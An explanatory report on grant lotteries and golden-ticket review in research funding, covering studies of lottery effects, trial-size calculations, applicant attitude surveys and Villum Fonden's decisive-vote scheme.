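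Shortening application forms has a poor record of saving applicants' time. Gross and Bergstrom cite an Australian health research funder that halved the length of its applications in 2014, after which researchers spent more time on them. Two NSF divisions introduced a short first stage in 2012 but dropped it after it failed to reduce the total workload much. The contest model predicts this because, as long as reviewers score the form, applicants will keep improving it until the prize no longer justifies more effort.

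Nobody scores Freiraum's expressions of interest, so polishing them can't improve an applicant's chances. Applicants and their collaborators still spent about 11 hours on a text of roughly 200 words, perhaps because they had to plan the project before they could describe it.

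## What do lotteries reveal about the effect of research funding?

When a funder chooses among proposals by lottery, the winners and losers differ only by luck. Following both groups is one of the few reliable ways to find out how a grant affects the person who wins it.

### Why winners look better than losers

Panels choose people they expect to do well, so winners would probably outperform losers even if the money had no effect. The gap between them has two parts:

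gap = effect of the grant + difference that would have existed without it

Suppose grant winners publish five papers a year and losers publish three. If the winners would have published four and a half without the money, the grant added half a paper a year, and the other one and a half papers in the gap reflect the panel's choice of winners. But nobody can observe what the winners would have published without the money.

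One partial remedy is to give more weight to losers who resemble the winners on paper. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (2026) applied this method to applicants for UK medical awards. Winners and losers differed by less than 0.04 standard deviations on every measure of publications and citations, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But the winners' later research income as lead investigators was 1.2 standard deviations higher. The method can adjust only for recorded differences. If the panel noticed that some applicants were more persuasive but nobody wrote that down, the estimated effect of the award includes the effects of their persuasiveness.

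In a fair draw, the second part of the gap is zero on average, because selection doesn't depend on applicants' ambition or the quality of their ideas. One group may still end up with stronger researchers by chance, but statisticians can calculate how large that error is likely to be.

### Just above and just below the line

Most funders don't draw lots, so economists often treat the funding cutoff as an approximate lottery. If there are 20 grants, the applicants ranked 20th and 21st are probably about equally good, but only one gets the money. Regression discontinuity compares applicants just above the cutoff with those just below it, after adjusting for any general tendency of applicants with better scores to do better.

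The Scientist's *Study* describes how Bol and his colleagues used this method on early-career grants from the main Dutch research funder. Applicants just above the funding line were two and a half times as likely to succeed in a later competition as those just below it. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect, in which early success makes later success more likely.

A much larger study, led by Vincent Traag at the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), suggests a smaller effect. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* summarizes the work, which covered 109,624 applications to 14 programmes in Europe and North America. Among all early-career applicants, 26% of winners won a later grant, compared with 15% of losers. Among those near the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. Most of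 the 11-point gap among all applicants therefore seems to reflect differences between winners and losers rather than the effect of the grant.

Early winners were also more likely to apply again, which seems to explain most of the remaining effect. Reviewers did not give them better scores. After the early-career decision, winners and losers near the funding line had similar citation rates, so there was no sign that the grant had raised citations.

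In the best-known discontinuity estimate for publications, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) put the gain from an NIH grant at only about one additional paper over five years. They thought this was too low, because rejected applicants may have found money elsewhere.

A real draw has two advantages over this method. The first is that chance alone decides who wins. Many funders don't follow their rankings exactly, and an official who moves a proposal above the funding line may have seen something special in it, in which case the applicants on either side differ by more than luck. The second is that a draw among all fundable proposals covers a wider range of applicants, while discontinuity results apply only to those near the line. The SNSF's tie-break lottery has only the first advantage because it includes only borderline cases.

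Even when the draw is fair, a lottery study can mislead unless it follows all the losers, including those who leave research. An earlier study found that rejected applicants who applied again later had higher citation rates than people who won the first time, as if the setback had made them stronger. Traag's team saw the same pattern near the funding line, but RoRI attributes it mainly to who reapplies. Rejected researchers are more likely to try again if their work has gone well in the meantime, so the comparison leaves out many whose work went badly.

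### What happened to 88 researchers in New Zealand

*The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) used the draw for New Zealand's Explorer Grants as a randomized trial. All 88 researchers in the study had proposals that passed the panel. The study followed them for an average of 3.8 years and compared those who won funding with those who didn't.

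Winners published at 0.95 times the rate of losers, with a 95% credible interval from 0.67 to 1.39. This is consistent with anything from a one-third cut in output to an increase of more than a third. For citations, the ratio was 1.06, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.43.

Philip Clarke, one of the researchers, called the results "inconclusive" and the study a proof of concept, according to HERC, his health economics group at Oxford.

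The sample was small and uneven. Liu and colleagues found that nearly half of the losers in the first seven rounds came from 2013, when an applicant's chance of winning the draw was 18%, compared with 85% in 2017. Researchers therefore need to compare winners with losers from the same round, or they could mistake changes in publishing over the years for an effect of the grant.

The grants were also modest, and some losers may have found other money for the same work, as unfunded applicants to Austria's 1000 Ideas programme often did. If many losers find other money, comparing winners with losers measures what one grant adds to other available funding, which could be much less than the value of having any funding at all.

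Counting papers may also miss the rare breakthroughs that exploratory grants are meant to produce. A researcher who spends two years on a strange idea instead of a safe one might publish just as much, or less if the idea fails. If a grant raised the chance of a breakthrough from 1% to 2%, a group of 88 people would probably produce one breakthrough or none. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 4,600 people.

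### How many researchers would be enough?

The interval for publications can be used to estimate how large a better trial would have to be. Ratios are easier to handle as logarithms, and a 95% interval is about 2 × 1.96 standard errors wide. So the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is:

(ln 1.39 − ln 0.67) / 3.92 = 0.19

Trials usually aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists. The true effect must then be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. Of these, 1.96 are needed to reach statistical significance, and the other 0.84 allow for bad luck. To detect a 10% gain in publications, the standard error must therefore be no more than:

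ln 1.10 / 2.8 = 0.034

That is about 5.5 times smaller than in New Zealand. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of people, so the trial would need about 5.5², or 30, times as many researchers. The same calculation for other effects gives this table:

| True gain in publications | Standard error needed | Researchers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.034 | 2,600 |
| 20% | 0.065 | 720 |
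| 50% | 0.145 | 150 |
| 70% | 0.189 | 85 |

The New Zealand trial was large enough to detect a gain of about 70%, which would be extraordinary for a small grant. If the true gain was 10%, the trial had only about an 8% chance of finding it.

These figures assume that a new trial would have a similar split between winners and losers and similar variation in how much people publish. They also take the gap between the two groups as given. If 40% of losers later found equivalent funding, a true gain of 10% would look like less than 6%, and the trial would need about 7,600 people. At the pace of the first seven rounds, Explorer Grants would take more than 200 years to reach even 2,600 entrants.

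The British Academy's Small Research Grants come much closer. More than 2,000 applications have passed the quality threshold and entered the draw, according to RoRI's *AFIRE Funders’ Forum Event series (2024-2025)*. Barnett and Clarke are analysing the results. The full analysis will include the draw's effect on what the grants achieve, according to the British Academy's *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial*. The trial now runs to 2028, according to *基金申请书难分高下，多国采用“抽签”打破评审僵局* (冯, 2026), a Chinese summary of a *Nature* feature.

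Even 2,000 applications may not be enough to measure the effect on publications. Some come from people who lost one draw and entered another, so there are fewer researchers than applications. The grants are also much smaller than New Zealand's, so a 10% gain in output may be too much to expect. It may be more realistic to test whether the funded project happened at all, or whether the winner later got a larger grant.

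### Does a lottery choose better than a panel?

Comparing the winners and losers of a grant lottery measures the effect of funding. It can't show whether the lottery was a good way to choose projects, because the same draw produced both groups. Grants might greatly increase what researchers achieve, even if panels and lotteries pick equally good projects. To compare the two methods, a funder would have to assign proposals at random to a panel or a lottery and compare the projects each funded.

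The Volkswagen Foundation came close to a randomised comparison of jury selection and lotteries when it compared its jury's favourites with projects drawn by lot, but it did not randomly split the proposals into two separate pools.

Comparing a lottery scheme with the one it replaced is less reliable, because the applicants and the rules may change at the same time. NERC (2025), the UK's public funder of environmental science, had this problem with Pushing the Frontiers, a scheme that included a draw. It found that awards under both the new scheme and its predecessors were biased against some minority groups, including disabled applicants, but it struggled to tell whether the new scheme was more or less biased.

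Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, worked out what a trial might involve at a large UK programme that evaluates health treatments. Proposals that met a minimum standard would go at random to a lottery or to the usual committee, and the trial would compare how much the funded research benefited patients. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, it would need 264 funded studies, which means 1,320 applications at a 20% success rate. They assume that the funder's panels could supply 180 applications a year, so making the awards would take 7.3 years. If the research then took another ten years to reach patients, the results would arrive about 17 years after the trial began.

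The trial itself might cost only about £1 million, because the funder would have spent the grant money anyway.

But the assumed effect of 0.4 standard deviations is optimistic. A lottery picks projects that are, on average, typical of its pool, so it can beat a committee by that much only if the committee's picks are 0.4 standard deviations worse than average. For a committee that funds its top fifth, this would require a correlation of about −0.29 between its ranking and the benefit to patients. That could happen if committees kept rejecting the risky projects with the largest payoffs. However, the evidence suggests that reviewers are weak judges of projects, rather than that they systematically favour worse ones.

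Testing whether a lottery does much worse than a committee would be more useful. Ruling out a loss of more than 0.2 standard deviations, again with 90% power, would take about 1,050 funded studies if the two methods were equally good. A funder with 180 applications a year would need 29 years just to make the awards. A single funder is unlikely to run such a trial, which supports Stafford and colleagues' case for several funders working together.

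Trials are more practical when the outcome appears early and there are many cases to count. Stafford and colleagues give the example of 100 applications, each with three investigators and four reviews, which provide 300 investigators and 400 reviews to study but only ten awards. A funder could therefore measure reviewers' workload or the diversity of applicants much sooner than scientific results.

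Randomly assigning proposals within one call to a lottery or panel review can't show whether a lottery attracts different applicants, because everyone applies under the same rules. To test this, the funder would have to assign whole calls to one method or the other and announce the method in advance. But applicants in the same call face the same conditions, so 20 calls with thousands of applicants would provide little more than 20 independent cases.

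Funders can answer some questions without running a real lottery. In what Stafford and colleagues call a shadow experiment, the funder makes its awards as usual and calculates what a lottery would have done. Suppose women submitted 40 of 100 acceptable proposals and received two of the panel's ten grants. A fair draw would give women four grants on average, but two or fewer about 15% of the time. One such result is therefore weak evidence of bias, but the same pattern over many rounds would be much stronger evidence. A shadow experiment can't show what the rejected projects would have achieved.

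No funder appears to be running a trial in 2025 or 2026 that randomly assigns proposals to a lottery or a panel. UKRI's *Metascience Research Grants Successful Projects* (2025) lists randomized trials of different prize structures, but none that compares a lottery with a panel. RoRI is working with funders on experiments with partial lotteries and with distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another's proposals. It is also running a shadow experiment, with UKRI as the leading participant, to test whether staff can predict which proposals are least likely to succeed. Stafford (2026) was recruiting funding schemes that would finish by the end of 2026.

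Funders can randomize parts of the selection process when they don't have to wait for research results. In a Dutch experiment that RoRI featured in its event series, half the panel members, chosen at random, saw full proposals, while the others saw only a one-paragraph summary and the applicant's CV. Withholding the full text made no detectable difference to the rankings.

IFP, a US think tank, proposes a trial in which NIH would randomly choose which of its review groups could use golden tickets, then track the novelty and impact of the projects each group funded.

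## Do researchers accept chance as a fair way to decide?

Most researchers who apply to a grant lottery accept the draw, at least for small exploratory grants and as long as experts have screened the proposals first. Support is weaker among unsuccessful applicants, and weaker still for awarding other kinds of grant by lottery. Many researchers feel that a funder should have a reason for choosing one applicant over another, even if they doubt that panels choose well.

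### The case for drawing lots

When a panel has one grant left and two proposals it can't separate, a draw gives both applicants the same chance. That is the closest the funder can get to meeting two equal claims with one grant. Splitting the money might leave both projects unable to start, and the fact that one applicant is older or applied first is no reason to prefer their project. Ulrike Bischler of the Volkswagen Foundation makes a similar argument in Research Professional News' *As more funders experiment with awarding grants by lottery*, and traces the practice of drawing lots back to the ancient Greeks.

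A draw also prevents bad reasons from deciding the outcome when a panel has run out of good ones. Bischler told Knoke that less experienced jury members may drop their own favourite and follow a senior colleague. EMBO, a European organization for life scientists, summarizes interviews with six funders that used partial lotteries or planned to. The funders' main motive was to decide fairly once peer review had reached its limits.

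Drawing lots also reflects uncertainty more accurately than ranking does. Ranking one proposal 20th and another 21st implies a difference that the panel may not have found. A column from the Prindle Institute, a US ethics centre, argues that a draw can console the losers because it makes the role of luck explicit. In The Transmitter's *How about adding an element of chance to grant review?* (2026), the neuroscientist Adrien Peyrache describes a Canadian panel that was discussing some applications for the fourth or fifth time. He is trying to introduce a lottery in a small sleep research programme.

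Shahar Avin, a philosopher of science, argues from results instead of fairness. In *Funding Science by Lottery* (2015), he points out that a research project's effects can change over time. He argues that peer review favours the familiar and that a random element can counteract this. His *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds* cites models, including his own, in which adding a random element works better than expert judgement alone. But real reviewers may be better or worse at predicting the future than the simulated ones.

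These arguments support different kinds of lottery. The argument from equal claims justifies a draw only when the panel can't tell proposals apart, as in the SNSF's tie-breaks. If one proposal is clearly better than another, giving them equal chances is unfair to the better one. Avin questions whether the panel can recognize the better proposal, and that argument can justify a wider draw.

Fairness may also matter less for grants than for some other scarce goods. Two patients who need the same kidney each have a claim to it, whereas a research grant exists mainly to benefit the public. On that view, a funder owes applicants an impartial review but not an equal chance of funding, and even a slight difference in expected benefit could justify choosing one applicant over another.

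### Should public money follow reasons?

At a Volkswagen Foundation conference in December 2022, critics argued that scientific quality must always be the main criterion and that abandoning peer review would make funding arbitrary. Nauta (2026), a professor of chip design, similarly argues in *Lottery proposals* that judgement is the foundation of science. He also expects lotteries and anonymous review to encourage researchers to submit AI-written proposals in bulk. To illustrate, he had an AI tool write a nonsensical plan to cool the planet with quantum chips, which took less than a second.

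A partial lottery should keep out that sort of proposal, because only proposals that experts judge fundable enter the draw. The funder can also explain why it used a draw. For example, it may have had ten good proposals, money for five, and no sound basis for choosing among them. That justifies the method but can't explain why one applicant won and another lost.

The reply is weaker if reviewers still had good reasons to prefer some proposals in the draw over others. That can easily happen in schemes such as the Explorer Grants, which draw lots among everything that passes the panel. Those schemes need a further justification, such as saving time or funding more unusual work. Nauta's concern about bulk submissions also remains, because a competent AI-written proposal might pass a lenient screen and each extra entry adds another chance of winning. Limiting entries per person would help.

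Roumbanis (2023), in *New Arguments for a pure lottery in Research Funding*, argues for removing expert review of proposals altogether. Universities would receive far more money directly for their researchers, and a pure lottery would distribute the rest. Roumbanis calls partial lotteries "decaf" because researchers still have to write and judge proposals, and reviewers can still be biased. Under the pure lottery plan, universities would still have to judge whom to hire, and Roumbanis accepts that this depends partly on the taste of senior academics.

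### Feedback, prestige and effort

In 2023, Davies and Ingram ran a small lottery at the University of Leeds to fund projects to improve its research culture, and asked the people involved what they thought of it (*Sceptics and champions*, 2025). Pairs of reviewers answered six yes-or-no questions about each proposal. Of 26 new proposals, 14 failed, six got a yes on every question and won funding outright, and six with a single no entered a draw for the remaining money, which covered only one of them.

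Twelve of the 31 applicants and seven of the 14 reviewers answered the questionnaire. Four applicants, including two who had won funding, were not at all convinced by the case for the draw. Three were somewhat convinced, and four were mostly or totally convinced. Too few people responded to measure opinion, but the comments show what bothered people.

One worry is that applicants learn nothing from a random draw, and DORA lists this lack of feedback as a weakness of lotteries without review. In a partial lottery, however, applicants who lose the draw learn that their proposal was good enough to enter it and may not need rewriting. In Times Higher Education's *British Academy trials awarding research grants by lottery*, the academy's Professor Swain welcomes the chance to help people decide whether to reapply.

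This works only if the funder clearly explains each result. New Zealand's HRC tells applicants whether their proposal was declined, fundable but not funded, or funded. At Leeds, one applicant couldn't tell from the email whether the proposal had failed the quality test or lost the draw.

Ordinary review doesn't always provide useful feedback either. Roumbanis notes that many applicants receive only scores or standard comments. In the Austrian survey, Vingre and colleagues asked unfunded applicants to the 1000 Ideas programme about their feedback. Only about 25 people answered, and roughly half had no confidence that the assessment had been thorough or unbiased.

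Winning a grant by lottery might also carry less prestige. A moderator at Leeds asked whether it was fair for researchers to cite such awards when seeking promotion. In Austria, 22% of 63 awardees and 30% of 246 unfunded applicants associated the draw with a smaller gain in reputation. Gerhard Fischerauer, a Volkswagen Foundation grantee, said the lottery made no significant difference at his university. Dagmar Simon, one of the scheme's evaluators, told Knoke that this was mainly because the foundation is so well regarded, and that people would probably have viewed a lesser-known funder's lottery differently.

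The Austrian Science Fund protects winners' prestige by never telling them whether the jury or the draw selected them. But this secrecy loses some of the honesty that makes a lottery attractive. Davies and Ingram instead suggest a brief line on a CV explaining that the grant scheme used randomization.

A Leeds applicant complained that the draw let reviewers avoid "difficult decisions about funding". Four of the seven reviewers said they had spent as much time and attention as usual, and the other three had too little experience to compare. Some felt more responsible, because each proposal they let into the draw reduced the others' chances. But one reviewer, when unsure how to score a proposal, hoped it might still get a chance in the draw. That is some evidence for the complaint, although leaving a doubtful case to chance may be better than pretending to be certain.

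Reviewers may not want to leave the choice to chance. CoARA's *Assessment lotteries* (2026), guidance from a coalition that wants to reform research assessment, warns that for some evaluators, admitting they can't identify the best proposals "feels like failing".

A draw can also exclude good reasons for choosing an applicant along with bad ones. One Leeds reviewer pointed out that panels sometimes give early-career researchers the benefit of the doubt, which isn't possible in a draw. The university had planned to repeat the draw if the result favoured a privileged group. Repeating it would have made that group's chance of winning lower than other applicants'. If a funder wants to favour some applicants, it would be more transparent to set unequal chances in advance.

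### Winners approve more than losers

Liu and colleagues invited 325 people who had applied for Explorer Grants between 2013 and 2019 to take a survey, and 126 replied (39%). Overall, 63% said the draw was acceptable for these grants, 25% said it wasn't, and 12% were unsure. Vingre and colleagues asked a similar question in Austria. In both countries, approval depended heavily on how the applicant had fared:

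| Applicants | Found the draw acceptable | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, funded | 78% (18 of 23) | 61% |
| New Zealand, passed the panel but lost the draw | 60% (3 of 5) | 36% |
| New Zealand, declined by the panel | 44% (21 of 48) | 24% |
| New Zealand, result not yet known | 74% (37 of 50) | 68% |
| Austria, funded | 81% of 52 | About 60% |
| Austria, unfunded | 57% of 185 | About 25% |

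The Austrian response rates are estimates based on the number of grants and applications.

Winners were also more likely to reply, which makes lotteries look more popular than they are. Among New Zealand respondents who knew their result, 55% approved of the draw. Weighting the answers by the actual size of each group reduces this to 50%. The same adjustment puts approval among all Austrian applicants at about 59%. A survey of winners alone would have overstated support by 28 percentage points in New Zealand and 22 in Austria.

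The Volkswagen Foundation's evaluators surveyed only winners, which left out the applicants behind the more than 95% of applications that failed. According to Knoke, 92% of respondents said that partial lotteries promote equal opportunities, 88% that they avoid conflicts of interest and unconscious bias, 84% that they encourage applications for risky research, and 80% that they improve its chances. Knoke doesn't give the number of respondents, but 123 grantees answered the survey by Röbbecke and Simon, 75% of those invited. The New Zealand and Austrian gaps can't be used to correct for the missing applicants, because the German survey asked about particular benefits of a draw, not whether it was acceptable.

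It is harder to tell whether winning makes people like lotteries or losing puts them off. The New Zealand applicants who were still waiting for a decision approved of lotteries almost as often as the winners did, which suggests that rejection, rather than winning, changes opinions. But the waiting applicants had applied in a later round, and the funder surveying them was about to decide on their proposals, though their answers were anonymous.

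The fairest comparison is between winners and losers of the draw itself, since only luck separates them. Thirteen of the 23 winners wanted lotteries for other types of grant, but none of the five losers who replied did. Five people are too few to settle the question. One successful applicant at Leeds was sure that losing would have made them "very negative" about the draw.

### Support for a limited role

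New Zealand applicants were less willing to see lotteries used for other types of grant, with 40% in favour, 37% against and the rest unsure. Ten suggested that funders should pay for outstanding proposals directly and draw lots among the remaining fundable ones. Liu and colleagues also cite an Australian survey in which 43% of researchers would accept a draw if a panel had ranked their proposal "Possibly Fund". Interviewees in the Austrian evaluation agreed that a draw should be only a final tie-break after expert assessment.

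Funders have also been cautious. When the British Academy announced its trial, it thought it was unlikely to extend the lottery to its fellowships. Nesta, a UK innovation foundation, thinks the case for random funding is strongest for small grants, where assessment costs a lot relative to the award. It warns that lotteries might not be politically acceptable for large research facilities.

Roumbanis (2019) cites a survey by Publons, a service that records reviewers' work, in which 78% of 4,700 reviewers said that peer review was the best way to allocate grants. This doesn't contradict the other surveys, because a partial lottery also uses peer review, and people can accept a method without thinking it is the best one.

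In Austria, 46% of awardees associated the draw with a higher risk of funding low-quality projects, close to the 51% of unfunded applicants who did. Since 81% of awardees found the draw acceptable, some must have accepted it despite this concern. They may have thought the benefits justified the risk. Among awardees, 54% associated the draw with better opportunities for risky research and 70% with a wider range of topics.

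Most applicants say the draw didn't change how they applied. In New Zealand, 75% reported no effect on the time they spent, while 16% spent less and 5% spent more. 69% said it hadn't affected how they approached or wrote the proposal. Liu and colleagues think this is because applicants still had to convince a panel before they could enter the draw. In Austria, only small minorities said the lottery had influenced their decision to apply or how they prepared, but just 60% of awardees and 48% of unfunded applicants said they knew about it when they applied.

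At Leeds, three of the 12 applicants who replied said the draw had discouraged them, though they applied anyway. Surveys of applicants leave out anyone who stayed away because of a lottery, so they probably overstate support among researchers as a whole.

Better explanations might win over some sceptics. CoARA advises funders to publish their randomization method, and says that even sceptical applicants and evaluators accept a lottery if the funder explains it well. One Leeds applicant wanted to know what AI model had done the randomization and how biased it might be, but the university had used a short script that put the numbers 1 to 6 in random order.

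## What happens when one reviewer can fund a proposal alone?

A golden ticket, like a lottery, stops the average score from deciding everything, but it relies on one reviewer's conviction instead of chance. Villum Fonden, a private Danish foundation, has used golden tickets since 2017 in its Villum Experiment programme, where each reviewer has one "decisive vote".

### How the decisive vote works

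The Villum Experiment funds ideas in the technical and natural sciences that will probably fail but could matter a great deal. A grant pays DKK 1–2 million (about €130,000 to €270,000) for up to two years. Reviewers see each applicant's anonymous proposal and budget, but not the CV and institutional letter submitted with them.

Villum Fonden's terms of reference for reviewers in the *Villum Experiment* divide the panel into four sub-panels by field, each with three to seven reviewers. All reviewers come from outside Denmark and must have no bias towards any part of Danish research. Three reviewers assess each proposal. They work alone and may not contact one another, so they cannot talk each other out of supporting a proposal.

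On Villum Fonden's *Villum Experiment* review sheet, reviewers rate the idea's originality, its potential impact and how unlikely it is to suit a conventional programme. They then give an overall score between "unsuitable" and "outstanding" and rate their confidence, and the foundation uses the confidence rating to break ties. Reviewers can also tick an optional box below the score to cast the decisive vote. Each reviewer can tick it for only one application, which should be "truly extraordinary", and must explain why.

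The foundation ranks the proposals by score, taking the decisive votes into account. Its staff and a working group then read the CVs of the top-ranked applicants and disqualify anyone without the expertise for the project, and the board makes the final decision. A decisive vote therefore doesn't guarantee funding, and the foundation says only that it "strives to grant" proposals that receive one. The CV check seems lenient, because Villum Fonden noted in the 2025 call that every applicant the panel had put forward in earlier rounds had passed.

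A Villum reviewer needs no support from colleagues, unlike a jury member who wants to use a wild card in Austria's 1000 Ideas programme.

### How many proposals can it rescue?

Suppose that each of three reviewers independently has a 20% chance of finding a proposal outstanding. The chances of winning over at least one reviewer, or at least two, are:

at least one = 1 − 0.8³ = 49%

at least two = (3 × 0.2² × 0.8) + 0.2³ = 10%

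If one enthusiastic reviewer were enough to fund a proposal, almost half of all proposals would qualify. In 2020, Villum Fonden funded 51 of nearly 500 applications, or just over 10%, so it could not have funded every proposal that had an enthusiastic reviewer (Villum Fonden, 2020).

The limit of one vote per reviewer deals with this. A reviewer who reads 60 proposals would find 12 of them outstanding, but has only one ticket. If the reviewer picks among the 12 at random, the chance of liking a given proposal and also spending the ticket on it is 0.2 × 1/12, or 1 in 60. With three reviewers, the proposal's chance of getting at least one ticket is:

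1 − (59/60)³ = 4.9%

So the chance drops from 49% to about 5% for any proposal that one reviewer in five would call outstanding. A proposal does better only if it is the kind that a reviewer would choose as their single favourite.

Some tickets will also go to proposals that would have been funded anyway, because Villum's reviewers vote without knowing what the others think. In the example, there is a 36% chance that at least one of the other two reviewers also finds the chosen proposal outstanding, in which case it would probably have won on its scores. The 2025 panel had 21 members, according to Villum Fonden's *Villum Experiment selection process*, so about 13 of their tickets would change the outcome. The number would be lower in practice, because real reviewers agree somewhat more often than chance and two of them might choose the same proposal.

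*Wildcard in the review panel* (Feliciani, 2026), a guide for the research assessment coalition CoARA, calls this a "postal" wildcard. The alternative is a "panel" wildcard, which reviewers can use during or after a discussion, so they can save it for a proposal that is about to be rejected. But a reviewer who has just heard everyone else criticize a proposal may not want to be seen backing it.

Villum Fonden does not appear to have published how many awards came from decisive votes, but the size of the panel sets an upper limit. The foundation made 52 awards in 2019, according to the Niels Bohr Institute, and 51 in 2020. An older version of the foundation's selection chart shows a panel of 15. If that was the panel in those years, decisive votes accounted for at most 29% of awards and probably changed the result for fewer than 20%.

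The number of tickets also depends on the workload. If 500 applications each need three readings, every member of a 15-person panel would have to read 100 proposals, and every member of a 21-person panel about 71. Villum Fonden worried that so much reading could harm the quality of selection, so in 2025 it switched to a lottery-first procedure that draws from expressions of interest. A smaller field gives each full proposal a better chance of a ticket, but it doesn't help applicants as a group. If 500 people enter the draw and the panel has 21 tickets, at most about 4% can receive one, however many the foundation invites to the second stage.

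### Does disagreement signal promise?

A golden ticket makes sense if a lone supporter has noticed something that the average score hides. Reviewers would have plenty of chances to use one. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) reports that in one Swiss National Science Foundation call, 53 of 239 unfunded proposals (22%) had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding line. The case for golden tickets depends on whether proposals like these turn out better than the others that the panel rejected.

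Scientists seem to think that disagreement among reviewers is a good sign. In an experiment, Carson and colleagues showed 313 NIH-funded biomedical scientists sets of four proposals, each with 30 invented scores from 1 to 9 (best), and asked them to rank the four. Participants would accept an average score 0.1 points lower if the variance of the scores, a measure of their spread, rose by 1. At that rate, a proposal with twenty 5s and ten 1s would be roughly level with one that got thirty 4s, even though its average is a third of a point lower.

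The average score still mattered far more than the variance. An increase of one standard deviation in the average raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 18 percentage points, compared with 1.8 points for a one-standard-deviation increase in variance. Participants also showed no added preference for proposals whose scores split into two camps. In a separate experiment with 250 other scientists, Carson and colleagues cut the budget after participants had chosen which proposals to fund, and the participants tended to drop those with the most disagreement.

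One argument for golden tickets is that bad reviews have too much influence. Carson and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a single negative review cut a proposal's chance of funding from about 55% to 25%. In their own experiment, though, replacing a middling score with the worst one hurt a proposal about as much as replacing it with the best one helped. The participants saw only numbers and short abstracts, so a critic speaking in a meeting could still have a stronger effect. The experiment also doesn't test whether the participants were right to favour disagreement, since nobody carried out the projects. Carson and colleagues wanted to study real outcomes but could not, because NIH does not share individual reviewers' scores.

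*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024), a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, examines ARPA-E, a US agency that funds ambitious energy research. ARPA-E's programme directors choose projects themselves after outside experts have reviewed the proposals. The directors tended to fund proposals on which the experts disagreed more, and they seemed to prefer those that reviewers called "creative". These choices did not significantly reduce short-term project performance.

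That is reassuring about the risk, but it isn't evidence that disputed projects do better. Short-term performance may not reveal much about an unusual idea, and the study can't show how the rejected proposals would have turned out. A programme director can also consult the reviews when choosing, whereas a Villum reviewer votes alone.

*Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* (Barnett, Glisson and Gallo, 2018) found that projects whose reviewers disagreed more were cited no more or less on average, and did not have more extreme results in either direction. The study covered 227 biomedical projects funded out of 2,063 applications to the American Institute of Biological Sciences, with a median of ten reviewers for each. Projects with the best average scores earned about twice the usual number of citations for their field and year.

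But hardly any of these projects had only one supporter, because such proposals got poor average scores and rarely won funding. When reviewers in the sample disagreed, it was usually because one of them was harshly critical. The study is therefore better evidence on whether to ignore a lone critic than on whether to trust a lone supporter.

### A test on rejected papers

To get around this problem, Wang used papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine learning conference that publishes its reviews and scores. A rejected paper can still appear elsewhere and be cited, unlike most rejected grant proposals, which never become projects. The study covers 10,625 papers rejected between 2017 and 2024, excluding 2020.

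For each year, Wang ranked the rejected papers in several ways and took enough from the top to equal 10% of the number accepted. The outcome was each paper's citation percentile after two years, compared with all the submissions from its year. The table shows how far each rule beat a random draw from the same rejected papers:

| Rule for choosing rejected papers | Gain over a random draw (percentile points) | 95% interval |
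|---|---|---|
| Best average score | 6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | 5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most variance in scores | 1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| Strongest lone support | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

"Strongest lone support" means the largest gap between a paper's top two scores, after adjusting for its average score and number of reviewers. Choosing papers this way was about as good as drawing lots, and 7.75 points worse than taking those with the next-best averages.

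Wang also paired papers from the same year with the same average score and number of reviewers, where only one paper in each pair had a score high enough for acceptance. For example, a paper scored 7, 4 and 4 might be paired with one scored 5, 5 and 5. Across 698 pairs, the papers with such a score were ahead by only 0.17 percentile points, with an interval from −2.6 to 2.8.

The second row of the table is more favourable to golden tickets. The "highest single score" rule did almost as well as the average, and it is closer than the "lone support" rule to what a Villum reviewer does when voting for a personal favourite. But its advantage disappeared once Wang adjusted for the average, because papers with the highest single scores tended to have good averages too. A funder could get much the same benefit without tickets by lowering its funding line a little. An NIH institute did this when it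 received extra money under the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act. According to a 2015 study that Wang cites, the 165 projects it funded from below the usual line showed no clear difference in citations per dollar from 458 that had met it.

These results make it less likely that lone support is a strong signal, but they don't settle the question for grants. Reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether the idea will work, and may disagree because their guesses differ. Conference papers report finished work, so their reviewers don't have to make that guess. ICLR reviewers also had no golden tickets, and a reviewer who must choose one favourite out of 60 may draw on a conviction that doesn't appear in the scores. Wang could find citation records for only 70% of the rejected papers, and chose the margin for calling two rules equivalent after looking at preliminary results.

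An average of percentiles is also a poor way to judge golden tickets. Supporters want them for rare breakthroughs, which barely raise the average. A paper at the 100th percentile scores only one point more than a paper at the 99th, even if it has ten times as many citations.

The value of a ticket may depend on who holds it. *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) found that evaluators' ability to predict how proposals turn out depends on their expertise. Villum Fonden looks for reviewers with broad knowledge of several disciplines. Their breadth may make them more open to strange ideas, but they are also less likely to know something about a proposal that the other two reviewers have missed.

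### What researchers have learned from Villum

The published studies of the Villum Experiment concern the programme as a whole, so they reveal little about the decisive vote.

*Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review* (Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider, 2025) examined 2,041 applications from the five rounds between 2017 and 2021. Women had slightly lower success rates than men, mainly in the life sciences. Reviewers did not know who had applied, so direct bias was an unlikely cause. The gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences in the mix of men and women across disciplines and for the shortage of highly experienced women among applicants.

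This suggests that hiding names doesn't produce equal success rates for men and women if the applicants differ in other ways. It can't show whether decisive votes, which let one reviewer fund a proposal alone, widened or narrowed the gap. Madsen and colleagues describe funding as depending solely on ranked scores and leave out the votes. Measuring the votes' effect on the gap would require men's and women's success rates with and without them.

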